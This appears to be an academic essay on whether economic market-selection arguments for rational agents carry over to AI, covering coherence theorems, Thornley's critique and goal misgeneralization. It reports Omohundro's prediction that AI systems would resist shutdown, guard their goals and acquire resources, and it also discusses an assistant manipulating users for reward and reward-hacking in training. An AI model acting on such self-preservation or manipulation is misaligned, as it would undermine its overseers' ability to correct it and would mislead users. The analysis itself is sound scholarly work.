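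A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how this could work. Two traders with equal wealth trade claims that pay out on heads or on tails. One believes that the chance of heads is 60%, the other that it is 50%. Each divides his money between the claims in proportion to the chances he sees, which is the best policy for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Every head then multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the ratio is

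$$1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40} \approx 7.5$$

The better forecaster now has 88% of the wealth. The price of a claim that pays one dollar on heads, which is the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth, has risen from 55 cents to about 59.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a general result of this kind in 2000, which Blume and Easley later extended. They assumed that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, and that the economy's total resources stay within bounds. If traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs keep a share of the wealth in the long run, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk.

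However, patience can outweigh accuracy. If the better forecaster in the example keeps 95% of his wealth invested each period and spends the rest, while the other trader keeps 97% invested, the less accurate trader will eventually own almost all the wealth. His extra saving adds slightly more to his relative wealth than his false belief takes away.

When markets are incomplete, false beliefs can lead people to save more. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs see that the asset is a poor investment at that price, so they spend more now and save less. This is their best choice, but they gradually lose their share of the market as a result.

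Selection also does not favor expected utility maximization as such. Suppose a gambler's utility equals his wealth, and he can repeatedly bet any part of it at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. He maximizes his expected wealth by staking everything each time, but his chance of surviving ten rounds is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. He almost certainly goes broke, even though he obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If he instead followed the Kelly rule, which here means always staking a fifth of his wealth, it would typically grow by about 2% a round. Someone who had learned that rule by rote would typically grow rich too. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that in asset markets, too, traders with rational rules can lose out to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality.

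### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that one central prediction of consumer theory needs neither rational consumers nor the removal of irrational ones. Suppose that a shopper divides an income $I$ between two goods by throwing a dart at the budget line, the set of all combinations that cost exactly $I$. As Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, writes it, the quantity bought of the first good is

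$$x = \frac{\alpha I}{p}$$

where $p$ is its price and $\alpha$, the share of income spent on it, is a random number between 0 and 1. If every share is equally likely, the average of $\alpha$ is 1/2 and average purchases are $I/2p$. With an income of 100 and a price of 1, shoppers buy anything from 0 to 100 units, and 50 on average. If the price rises to 2, nobody can afford more than 50 units, and average purchases fall to 25.

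Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such shoppers on a spreadsheet with prices of 1, 2 and 4. Of the 14 whose purchases he lists, 8 bought more at a higher price at least once. Average purchases across the whole sample still fell as the price rose, from 42.6 to 22.7 and then to 14.5.

Part of this fall occurs because a higher price makes shoppers poorer. Economists separate out this effect by giving shoppers enough extra income to buy what they bought before. When both goods cost 1, the average shopper buys 50 units of each. After the price of the first good doubles, this combination costs 150. With an income of 150, random shoppers buy an average of 150/4 = 37.5 units of the first good, which is still less than 50.

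Individual shoppers remain irrational. Take one who bought exactly 50 units of each good, received the extra income and threw another dart. She will land anywhere from 0 to 75 units of the first good. If she lands on 60, she also gets 30 of the other. At the old prices this would have cost only 90, so she could have had it, with money to spare, when she chose 50 of each. No stable utility function in which more is better can produce both choices, and she has a one-in-three chance of contradicting herself in this way. Yet the average purchases are exactly those of a consumer who maximizes

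$$U = x^{1/2}\, y^{1/2}$$

where $y$ is the quantity of the other good. It is therefore true that these shoppers on average buy as if they maximized $U$, though not one of them does.

Becker also considered shoppers who stick to their habits. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, explain that after a price rise, those who used to buy a lot of the good can no longer afford as much, while the others can carry on as before, so average consumption falls again. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that budgets cause the fall, however shoppers make their decisions.

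This preserves the prediction but weakens the case for the theory. If random shoppers also buy less when the price rises, economists cannot count falling purchases as evidence that shoppers maximize. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and concludes that the as-if defence is weak. Economists also use the theory to judge whether people are better off, assuming that people choose what they prefer. If shoppers chose at random, their average purchases would be the same but would not show what anyone prefers.

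Budgets alone also don't determine how purchases respond to prices. Peck's result requires the distribution of $\alpha$ to stay the same when prices change. If a perfume seemed more desirable at a price of 2 than at 1, and the average share of income spent on it rose from 40% to 90%, average purchases would rise from 40 units to 45. Even with a stable distribution, random choice gets the direction of the change right but not necessarily its size. It implies that a 10% price rise cuts purchases of any good by about 9%, whereas Peck's example of an estimate that policymakers might use is a 6% fall for cigarettes.

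Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker had shown how random shoppers respond to prices but had not explained where the prices come from or why they should move towards the level at which supply equals demand.

### Traders with no intelligence

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder studied how prices form, using experiments that Sunder (2023) recounts in *The importance of structural rationality*. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Among the 12 traders, each seller knew only what each unit would cost him, and each buyer knew only what each unit was worth to her. In one market, supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86. The business students who traded in it did not know this range, but their prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

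Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with computer programs they called zero-intelligence traders. A seller's program asked for a random price between its cost and $200. A buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and what the unit was worth to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn. The only restriction was that they could not propose a trade at a loss.

The main measure of success was allocative efficiency, which is traders' total gains as a percentage of the maximum possible. If a unit costs its seller $60 and is worth $100 to its buyer, trading it creates a gain of $40 at any price in between. If a buyer who values it at only $70 gets it instead, the gain is $10. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that across five markets with different supply and demand, both the students and the restricted programs achieved close to 99%. Programs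 that could also trade at a loss achieved no more than about 90%, and their prices did not converge. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months searching for a bug to explain the result.

The no-loss rule explains this result because it makes the right trades more likely. A buyer who values a unit at $180 bids a random amount up to $180, and one who values it at $60 bids a random amount up to $60, so the first outbids the second five times out of six. The wrong trades can still happen, and Gode and Sunder found that efficiency could fall to about 80% in a simplified model with unlimited numbers of low-value buyers and high-cost sellers.

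Gjerstad and Shachat later argued, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, that the random-bidding programs' prices do not converge in any useful sense. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for these programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past trades to estimate which offers others would accept and chose their own offers accordingly. Random bidding may allocate most goods efficiently, but stable prices seem to require some learning.

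Gjerstad and Shachat also object to calling the no-loss rule a discipline that the market imposes. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it has no information about what a good is worth to her, so it cannot stop her from bidding $90 for something she values at $70. Avoiding such trades is a modest form of rationality, which Gode and Sunder built into their traders. Sunder now writes that he and Gode assumed traders have the judgment to avoid losses. This makes the result less surprising but still important, since avoiding losses is much easier than maximizing.

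The programs also had many chances to make a good trade, because they could keep submitting new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency and that learning becomes much more valuable. Ladley adds that Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten reran the original simulations in 1997 and found that the programs imitate human markets well only when supply and demand are roughly symmetric. In other work, efficiency fell when traders could trade in several linked markets.

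### When errors do not cancel

Becker's shoppers throw their darts independently, so their deviations from the average mostly cancel out. Suppose that each of $n$ people makes an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated, the average across 10,000 people is typically off by 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average is typically off by about 3.2, and adding more people hardly helps.

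People share many of the errors that behavioral economists study. When Tversky and Kahneman described a disease programme in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, they moved most people in the same direction, and a larger sample would not have removed the effect. Ladley describes simulations by John Duffy and Utku Ünver in which nearly random traders based their bids partly on a common anchor. These traders produced bubbles and crashes like those in experiments with people.

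Arbitrage might allow a few well-informed people to correct errors shared by many. Eugene Fama argued in 1965 that if enough sophisticated traders recognize when a share has risen above its true value, they may prevent a bubble by selling it. But selling is risky. Suppose a share is worth $100 and enthusiasts have bid it up to $120. An arbitrageur borrows shares and sells them, planning to buy them back at $100. If the enthusiasts push the price to $150 first, she has lost $30 a share on paper. Her lenders may demand more collateral or her clients may withdraw their money, forcing her to buy at $150, which pushes the price even higher. Bradford DeLong and colleagues named this danger "noise trader risk" in 1990. They also showed that traders with false beliefs can earn higher expected returns by taking on more risk, though Blume and Easley point out that high expected returns do not ensure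 survival. Many errors, such as a person's poor choice of pension, also offer no opportunity for arbitrage because nobody else can trade against them.

A few irrational people can also change what it is rational for everyone else to do. Suppose that each of many firms does best by charging 10 plus nine-tenths of the average price, so they all charge 100. Costs then fall, and the best price becomes 5 plus nine-tenths of the average. If every firm adjusted, they would all charge 50. But a tenth of the firms keep charging 100 out of habit. If the others charged 50 anyway, the average would be 55. Because their best price depends on the average, the others instead settle at about 74, and the average is about 76. A tenth of the firms have prevented slightly more than half of the fall in the average price from 100 to 50.

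The reverse happens if each firm does best by moving its price in the opposite direction from the average. If the best price were 95 minus nine-tenths of the average, the equilibrium would again be 50. With a tenth of the firms stuck at 100, the others would price below 50, and the average would be about 53. An economist therefore cannot tell how much a few irrational agents matter from their number alone.

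### Market features that each result needs

| Result | Features it needs |
|---|---|
| The most profitable habits spread among firms | Firms keep their habits, profits lead to growth, competition removes the losers, and the same habits stay profitable for long enough |
| The surviving firms act like profit maximizers | All of the above, and some firm has found the best method, no firm can gain by hurting its rivals, and maximizing profit does not raise the risk of bankruptcy |
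| Accurate investors end up with the wealth | People can trade claims on every event, some of them have accurate beliefs, and these people are as patient as the rest |
| Average purchases fall when a price rises | Budgets limit what people can buy, there are many buyers, and a higher price does not lead them to spend a much larger share of their income on the good |
| Goods go to the people who value them most | Traders use a double auction, refuse trades at a loss and can bid repeatedly, and supply and demand are roughly symmetric |
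| Individual errors hardly affect the total | Errors are independent, or arbitrageurs can afford to wait, and people do not gain by following the crowd |

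## Which assumptions of the ideal-agent model could hold for AI

The market arguments concern large groups of firms, traders or shoppers, whose individual members may be far from ideal. Writers on AI usually apply the ideal-agent model to predict what a single system will do, so there may be no group in which its mistakes could cancel out. In that case, the model's assumptions must be true of the system itself, or false in ways that do not make the prediction wrong. The five most important assumptions are that the system can rank any two options (complete preferences), its rankings contain no loops (transitive preferences), it has one utility function that never changes, it acts as a single decision-maker, and it has unlimited computation.

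### Five assumptions read in three ways

Musgrave's distinction between negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions in economics is also useful for AI. Suppose that a hospital lets an AI system buy its equipment, and the finance director forecasts the purchases by treating the system as an ideal agent. The system cannot rank a new scanner against a new ambulance, so its preferences are incomplete. The director may reply that the system hardly ever has to choose between the two, which is a negligibility claim. She may restrict her forecast to choices between scanners, which the system can rank, and this is a domain claim. Or she may treat completeness as a heuristic assumption and plan to allow for gaps in a later model. The other four assumptions can be read in the same three ways, and different observations count against each reading.

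| Assumption | Negligibility claim | Domain claim | Heuristic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | Gaps in the ranking hardly affect purchases. Fails if spending depends heavily on how the system settles choices it has no view on. | The model covers only options that the system can rank. Fails if forecasts go wrong for these options. | A later model will include gaps. Fails if including them does not improve the forecasts. |
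| Transitive preferences | Loops are rare and cheap. Fails if the system keeps paying for exchanges that bring it back to where it began. | The model covers only systems that show no loops in tests. Fails if such a system's purchases differ from the forecast. | A later model will treat loops as random errors. Fails if the loops follow a pattern that random errors would not produce. |
| One fixed utility function | What the system pursues hardly varies. Fails if a trivial rewording of its instructions changes what it buys. | The model covers only settings in which the system's goals stay the same. Fails if forecasts go wrong within such a setting. | A later model will let utilities depend on the setting. Fails if every new setting needs new utilities. |
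| Single decision-maker | Copies and components rarely conflict. Fails if one copy keeps cancelling another's orders. | The model covers only programs that act alone. Fails if forecasts go wrong for a program acting alone. | A later model will describe bargaining between the parts. Fails if it predicts purchases no better. |
| Unlimited computation | More thinking time would hardly change the choices. Fails if the system buys different equipment with ten times as long to decide. | The model covers only problems that the system has time to solve exactly. Fails if it picks a worse option in one of these. | A later model will include the cost of thinking. Fails if the cost that fits one task does not fit the next. |

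To test any of the domain claims, the director first has to establish that a purchase falls within the domain, by some means other than checking whether the forecast came true.

### Omohundro's claim about advanced AI

Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, agreed with behavioral economists that the ideal agent is a poor model of people. But he predicted that classical economic theory would be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people" (Omohundro, 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*).

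His reason was that evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that occur. He described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) added that competitors in a market likewise put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that can rewrite itself could look for all its possible weaknesses in advance and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. Omohundro argued that, in the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) described this as convergence to an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

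If he is right, a self-improving system could compare itself with designs that nobody has built, whereas market competition only required Alchian's firms to do better than their actual rivals. The system would still have to think of those designs and judge them correctly.

Omohundro (2007) used the model in *The Basic AI Drives* to predict that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it will try to stay on, and it will also try to acquire resources that help it win more.

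Omohundro concluded, rather than assumed, that an agent's utility function would stay fixed. A robot whose goal is to win at chess can expect to win fewer games if that goal changes, so it has a reason to protect it. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and letting others know about it.

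He treated unlimited computation as a simplification that a better model could drop. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, proposed that a system should decide how to use its own computing resources in the way it decides everything else. Suppose two programs share 12 gigabytes of memory. With $s$ gigabytes, the first takes $4/s$ seconds to run and the second takes $1/s$. An equal split gives a total of 4/6 + 1/6 = 0.83 seconds. The best split gives the first program 8 gigabytes and the second 4, for a total of 4/8 + 1/4 = 0.75 seconds. At that point, a little more memory would speed up either program by the same amount:

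$$\frac{4}{8^2} = \frac{1}{4^2} = \frac{1}{16}$$

Omohundro's rule for dividing memory among programs has the same form as the rule that a firm should produce until marginal revenue equals marginal cost. He applied the same reasoning to thinking time. A system that thinks about what to do, and then about how long to think, need not continue forever, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thinking. But the system can find the best way to divide memory only if it knows how memory affects each program's speed. Omohundro suggested that it could learn this from experience, which would take some of the computation it is trying to save.

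### Who belongs to the domain?

Someone who applies the model only to advanced AI can say that a system with a loop in its preferences is not advanced enough, and count a system without one as a success. But if "advanced" means only "consistent", the claim that advanced systems are consistent is true by definition. No present evidence can count against it, and it predicts nothing about future systems.

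The defender therefore has to define "advanced" before the test, without referring to consistency. For instance, the claim could be that any system able to complete a day's work by a skilled programmer will show loops in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. If a system can do that work but shows loops in 8% of the sets, the claim is false. A defender who expects consistency only from much more capable systems can still predict a trend, such as loops becoming rarer as programming ability improves. If loops do not become rarer across existing systems, that is evidence against the trend, though a defender might still hope that it begins later.

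Omohundro defined a self-improving system as one that has models of its own program and hardware, can reason about changes to itself, and can change every part of itself. An engineer could check whether a system meets this definition without knowing its preferences. However, Omohundro said in 2007 that no such system existed, so nobody could then test his claim that self-improving systems become consistent. The claim also does not cover systems that can change only some parts of themselves, or systems that become consistent because their developers train them to be.

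### The coherence argument

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become ideal agents because agents that fall short of the ideal lose resources for nothing. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley sets out this coherence argument in order to criticize it. Its first premise is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies. The argument concludes that these systems can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

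The first premise is most convincing for circular preferences. Suppose the hospital's system prefers scanner B to scanner A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $100 to exchange a scanner for one it prefers. It starts with A and $10,000.

| Step | Scanner after the trade | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $10,000 |
| Pays to exchange A for B | B | $9,900 |
| Pays to exchange B for C | C | $9,800 |
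| Pays to exchange C for A | A | $9,700 |

The system now has scanner A again and $300 less. After 33 rounds, it has scanner A and $100. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but leave it worse off. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need $u(B) > u(A)$, $u(C) > u(B)$ and $u(A) > u(C)$, which would make $u(A)$ greater than itself.

Inconsistent beliefs can also lose a person money. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 60% chance of landing tails will spend up to 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same on one that pays $1 on tails. A bookmaker who sells both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1, however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

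A money pump harms an agent only if someone operates it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competitive markets eliminate the traders who run money pumps, which protects people with incoherent preferences. If so, markets may sometimes remove the pressure to be consistent rather than create it. But an agent with incoherent preferences can also waste resources without being exploited. In one of Omohundro's examples, someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving in a circle.

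The second premise is more doubtful when the losses are small. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximizer. Finding and repairing every inconsistency might cost the hospital's system more than the occasional $300 loss. Omohundro's condition that repairs must not be too expensive allows for this, so advanced systems may keep some inconsistencies.

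### Thornley's objection

Thornley argues that the first premise is false and that none of the theorems people cite for it establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey show which preferences a utility function can represent, but they are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

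Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The whole case therefore depends on whether any money pump works against incomplete preferences.

Thornley's example is an agent that has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither, so it may be indifferent. If it is, adding a dollar to the egg should make it choose the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, yet the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

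Now suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for the egg and the dollar, and then offers the egg back for the album. Since the agent has no preference against either trade, it might accept both trades and end up with the egg but without the dollar.

It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album rather than take back the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. He also shows that the policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

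If this is right, an AI system could avoid every such money pump and still not be an ideal agent. The threat of a money pump would then not be a good reason to expect advanced systems to have no gaps, though they might still have none.

### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to Thornley's title because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is clearly about coherence in a broader sense. Thornley answered that people may use the term as they like, but that a theorem that isn't about dominated strategies cannot support the first premise.

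Other commenters found problems with the policy itself. In one commenter's example, an agent gives up a 50% chance of $100 for a 90% chance, wins nothing, and is then offered a 49% chance of $100. The policy forbids the agent to accept, because a 49% chance is worse than the 50% chance it turned down. Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if the agent has not learned the result of a gamble in the meantime. With that restriction, the agent can accept the 49% chance.

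An agent can also do badly by passing up free money. Suppose the agent has the egg, and can exchange it for the album and then exchange the album for the egg and a dollar. John Wentworth proposed that agents with gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Thornley points out that such an agent refuses the first exchange and so never gets the dollar. Thornley's own agent accepts it because it knows the second offer is coming.

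This foresight is the weakest part of his case. In the comments, he considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may pick C. If it then pays a cent to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A, it ends up with A, two cents poorer than if it had picked A at the start. An agent that saw the later trades coming would pick A. But Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that one can assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do. He conceded that without it, there may be some reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences.

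One reply is that an agent that remembers what it has turned down may look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, especially after a long life. For example, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg alone. Thornley said he was still working out his view on this. A second commenter noted that the agent might become fully consistent in this way only after a very long time, if at all. Its choices are also hard to predict. A copy of the agent that has never given up the egg and the dollar might trade the album for the egg. The utility function that fits each copy therefore depends on its history, and an observer cannot know it in advance.

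Thornley gave a different answer to a commenter who said that decision theory is only about external behaviour. An agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. Predicting whether it will stop requires knowing what its preferences are about, which its trades so far do not show.

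Another commenter made a negligibility claim, that a powerful AI system might satisfy all the axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, no utility function would fit it, but this would hardly affect what it does. Thornley replied that he was arguing that some agents without a utility function are safe from money pumps even in principle, not that money pumps are rare in practice. The gaps could also be larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss Thornley's later proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences on purpose, so that they do not resist being shut down.

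Two commenters had different views on whether an advanced system would leave large gaps in its preferences if nobody designed them. One expected it to think harder about the egg and the album until it found out which it valued more. The other suggested that this could take too much computation, that a system might copy the gaps in human values, or that developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. These are guesses about how particular systems will work, and a theorem about preferences cannot settle them.

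An economist could also keep utility functions but give the agent more than one. Suppose the egg scores 10 for money and 2 for sentiment, the egg with a dollar scores 11 and 2, and the album scores 1 and 10. If the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both scales and higher on one, it prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but cannot rank either against the album. This drops two of the model's assumptions together, because the agent cannot rank every pair of options and resembles a committee whose members each have a veto.

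### Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on expected utility as a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept Thornley's objection and also deny that rationality requires complete preferences, a question he left open. They argue that even if coherence arguments worked, expected utility would be a poor tool for analysing AI systems and not the only sensible goal for designing them.

One reason is the amount of computation required. They cite a result by Camara that agents can efficiently choose in line with the axioms for certain simple classes of utility functions, but not for many others. To see why the form of the function matters, suppose a system can approve or reject each of 60 projects. If the value of each project does not depend on the others, the system can consider them one at a time, which takes 60 evaluations. If any project may affect the value of any other, it may have to compare all $2^{60}$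 combinations, or about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. At a billion a second, this would take more than 36 years. A system that cannot wait that long has to approximate the best choice or replace its utility function with a simpler one. If it replaces the function, it may obey every axiom and still do badly by its original goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the theory predicts too little. A system that does nothing still maximizes a utility function that ranks doing nothing highest. To predict that an AI system will seek power, a theorist has to add assumptions about which utility functions it might have. They recommend that researchers study how developers train and build particular systems, what makes systems competitive, and what systems can do with limited computation. The first requires a process model, which Friedman thought economists could do without.

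For designers, they propose something close to a domain restriction. A tool such as an image classifier or a code generator can have complete preferences within one task and none that extend beyond it. Giving a general-purpose assistant a separate reward for each task is not enough, as long as it adds the rewards up:

$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $c_t$ is the task the user has set. Suppose the assistant can earn 1 for each easy question and 0.4 for each hard one. If a user planned to ask ten hard questions, the assistant would earn 4, but it would earn 10 if it persuaded the user to ask ten easy ones instead. An assistant that maximizes this sum therefore has a reason to manipulate the user.

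Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving an AI system a preferential gap between different series of tasks. The system would prefer good answers to bad ones for any question it had, but would have no preference between a day of hard questions and a day of easy ones. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale, and they do not claim that systems with complete preferences must be unsafe. But their proposal shows that completeness can be a design choice. If engineers succeed in leaving it out, a forecaster who assumes complete preferences will predict manipulation that does not happen.

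### Defining an as-if agent

The system that does nothing is a special case of a general result. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) belongs to a research programme that studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it is one. The programme always defines an as-if agent relative to a formal theory of rationality R and cognitive parameters C, such as a goal and some beliefs. A system qualifies if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that R prescribes for an agent with those parameters. A thermostat can qualify for one choice of parameters and not for another.

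In McGregor and colleagues' simple theory of rationality, an agent tries to maximize the probability that a success event happens at least once. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for an environment and a definition of success that would make these responses the best possible. This environment represents what the system "believes" and need not resemble the real one.

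A theorist can always describe a system's behaviour as optimal for some goal. If the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random, there is even an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, because any departure from it makes success impossible forever. By this standard, the hospital's system is an ideal agent even while it trades its scanners in a circle, because one can define success as completing exactly those trades. We therefore learn nothing about an AI system by finding that it acts as if it had some goal. The theorist's description can fail only if the theorist specifies the goal and the beliefs in advance and uses them to predict the behaviour.

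Even a sensible goal can make an agent's beliefs hard to infer from its behaviour. In one example, an agent's first step has a 90% chance of succeeding and taking it to place X. If the step fails, the agent ends up in place Y. It cannot tell where it is or whether the step succeeded. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first success. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because A would succeed only in X, where the agent has already succeeded. An observer who sees this choice might conclude that the agent is certain it is in Y, when the chance is only 10%.

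The framework can also relax the assumption of unlimited computation by comparing a system only with others that have the same limits. The best behaviour under such limits may be random. Suppose a driver has to go straight on at the first junction and turn at the second, but cannot tell them apart or remember passing one. The driver will fail by always turning or by never turning, but going straight on with probability $p$ at each junction succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 1/4 when $p$ is 1/2. No driver with the same limits could do better, even though making different choices at identical junctions might look inconsistent to an observer.

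McGregor and colleagues do not yet have a way to rank the descriptions that fit a system. Their mathematics lets us describe a thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, or equally as believing that it must switch on and off exactly as it does or fail forever. They think only the first kind of description is likely to be useful, and suspect that a theory of limited agents could explain why.

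## Whether training selects for maximizing behaviour as markets are said to do

Omohundro expected AI systems to become consistent by rewriting themselves. At present, their developers make most of the changes, through training. Like Alchian's market, training selects for good results, regardless of the reasoning or habits that produced them. If this selection is strong enough, economists could treat a trained network as a maximizer for the same reason that Friedman treated a surviving firm as one.

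### Training and markets compared

| | Market | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Firms with different habits | The weights of a single network, which are its adjustable numbers |
| What counts as success | Profit | Low error in predicting text, and later high reward on tasks |
| What success changes | Profitable firms grow and others shrink or go bankrupt, though no firm has to change its habits | Each step shifts the weights towards values that would have scored better |
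| When the test ends | When the firm closes | Usually when the developer releases the network, unless the developer keeps training it |

On the tasks it covers, training has advantages that markets lack. Alchian's nearsighted firm had no benchmark for judging the result of a change. When a network learns to predict text, the training procedure calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher value would have reduced the error, then adjusts all the weights together. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the procedure can compare many attempts at the same task, whereas a firm goes through each year only once. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that researchers with a simulator can generate millions of trial runs at negligible cost.

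However, training by reward can reinforce only what the network actually does. Suppose a network solves a puzzle by method A with probability $p$, which earns a reward of 1, and otherwise uses method B, which earns nothing. Training adjusts a number $\theta$ that sets this probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

The average reward is $p$, so it rises with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. This rate is 0.25 if the network uses method A in half of its attempts, but only about 0.000001 if it uses method A in one attempt in a million. Training starts 250,000 times more slowly in the second case. If the developer samples 100,000 attempts, method A will probably not appear. Similarly, a better way of running a business cannot spread until some firm tries it.

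Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior strategy without giving any sign of it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, suggests that this has happened to current language models, many of which probably never tried certain kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward in training. A network may therefore score very well without maximizing its score, even on its training tasks.

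### Different goals with the same score

A network may behave outside its training tasks in ways that nobody has scored. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

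Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, so more training on the same levels would not have favoured getting the coin. Success rates can make it hard to tell which of the two an agent has learned. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

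Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in 55% of such levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward. Few markets would ruin a firm over a difference that small. But training is not always so sensitive. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that such goals can persist because an agent with the wrong goal is still close to optimal if situations that distinguish the goals are rare in training.

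An agent with the wrong goal may nonetheless act as if it had a utility function. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They retrained most of these agents on a second object. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, some with shapes or colours it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. To test for consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

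$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

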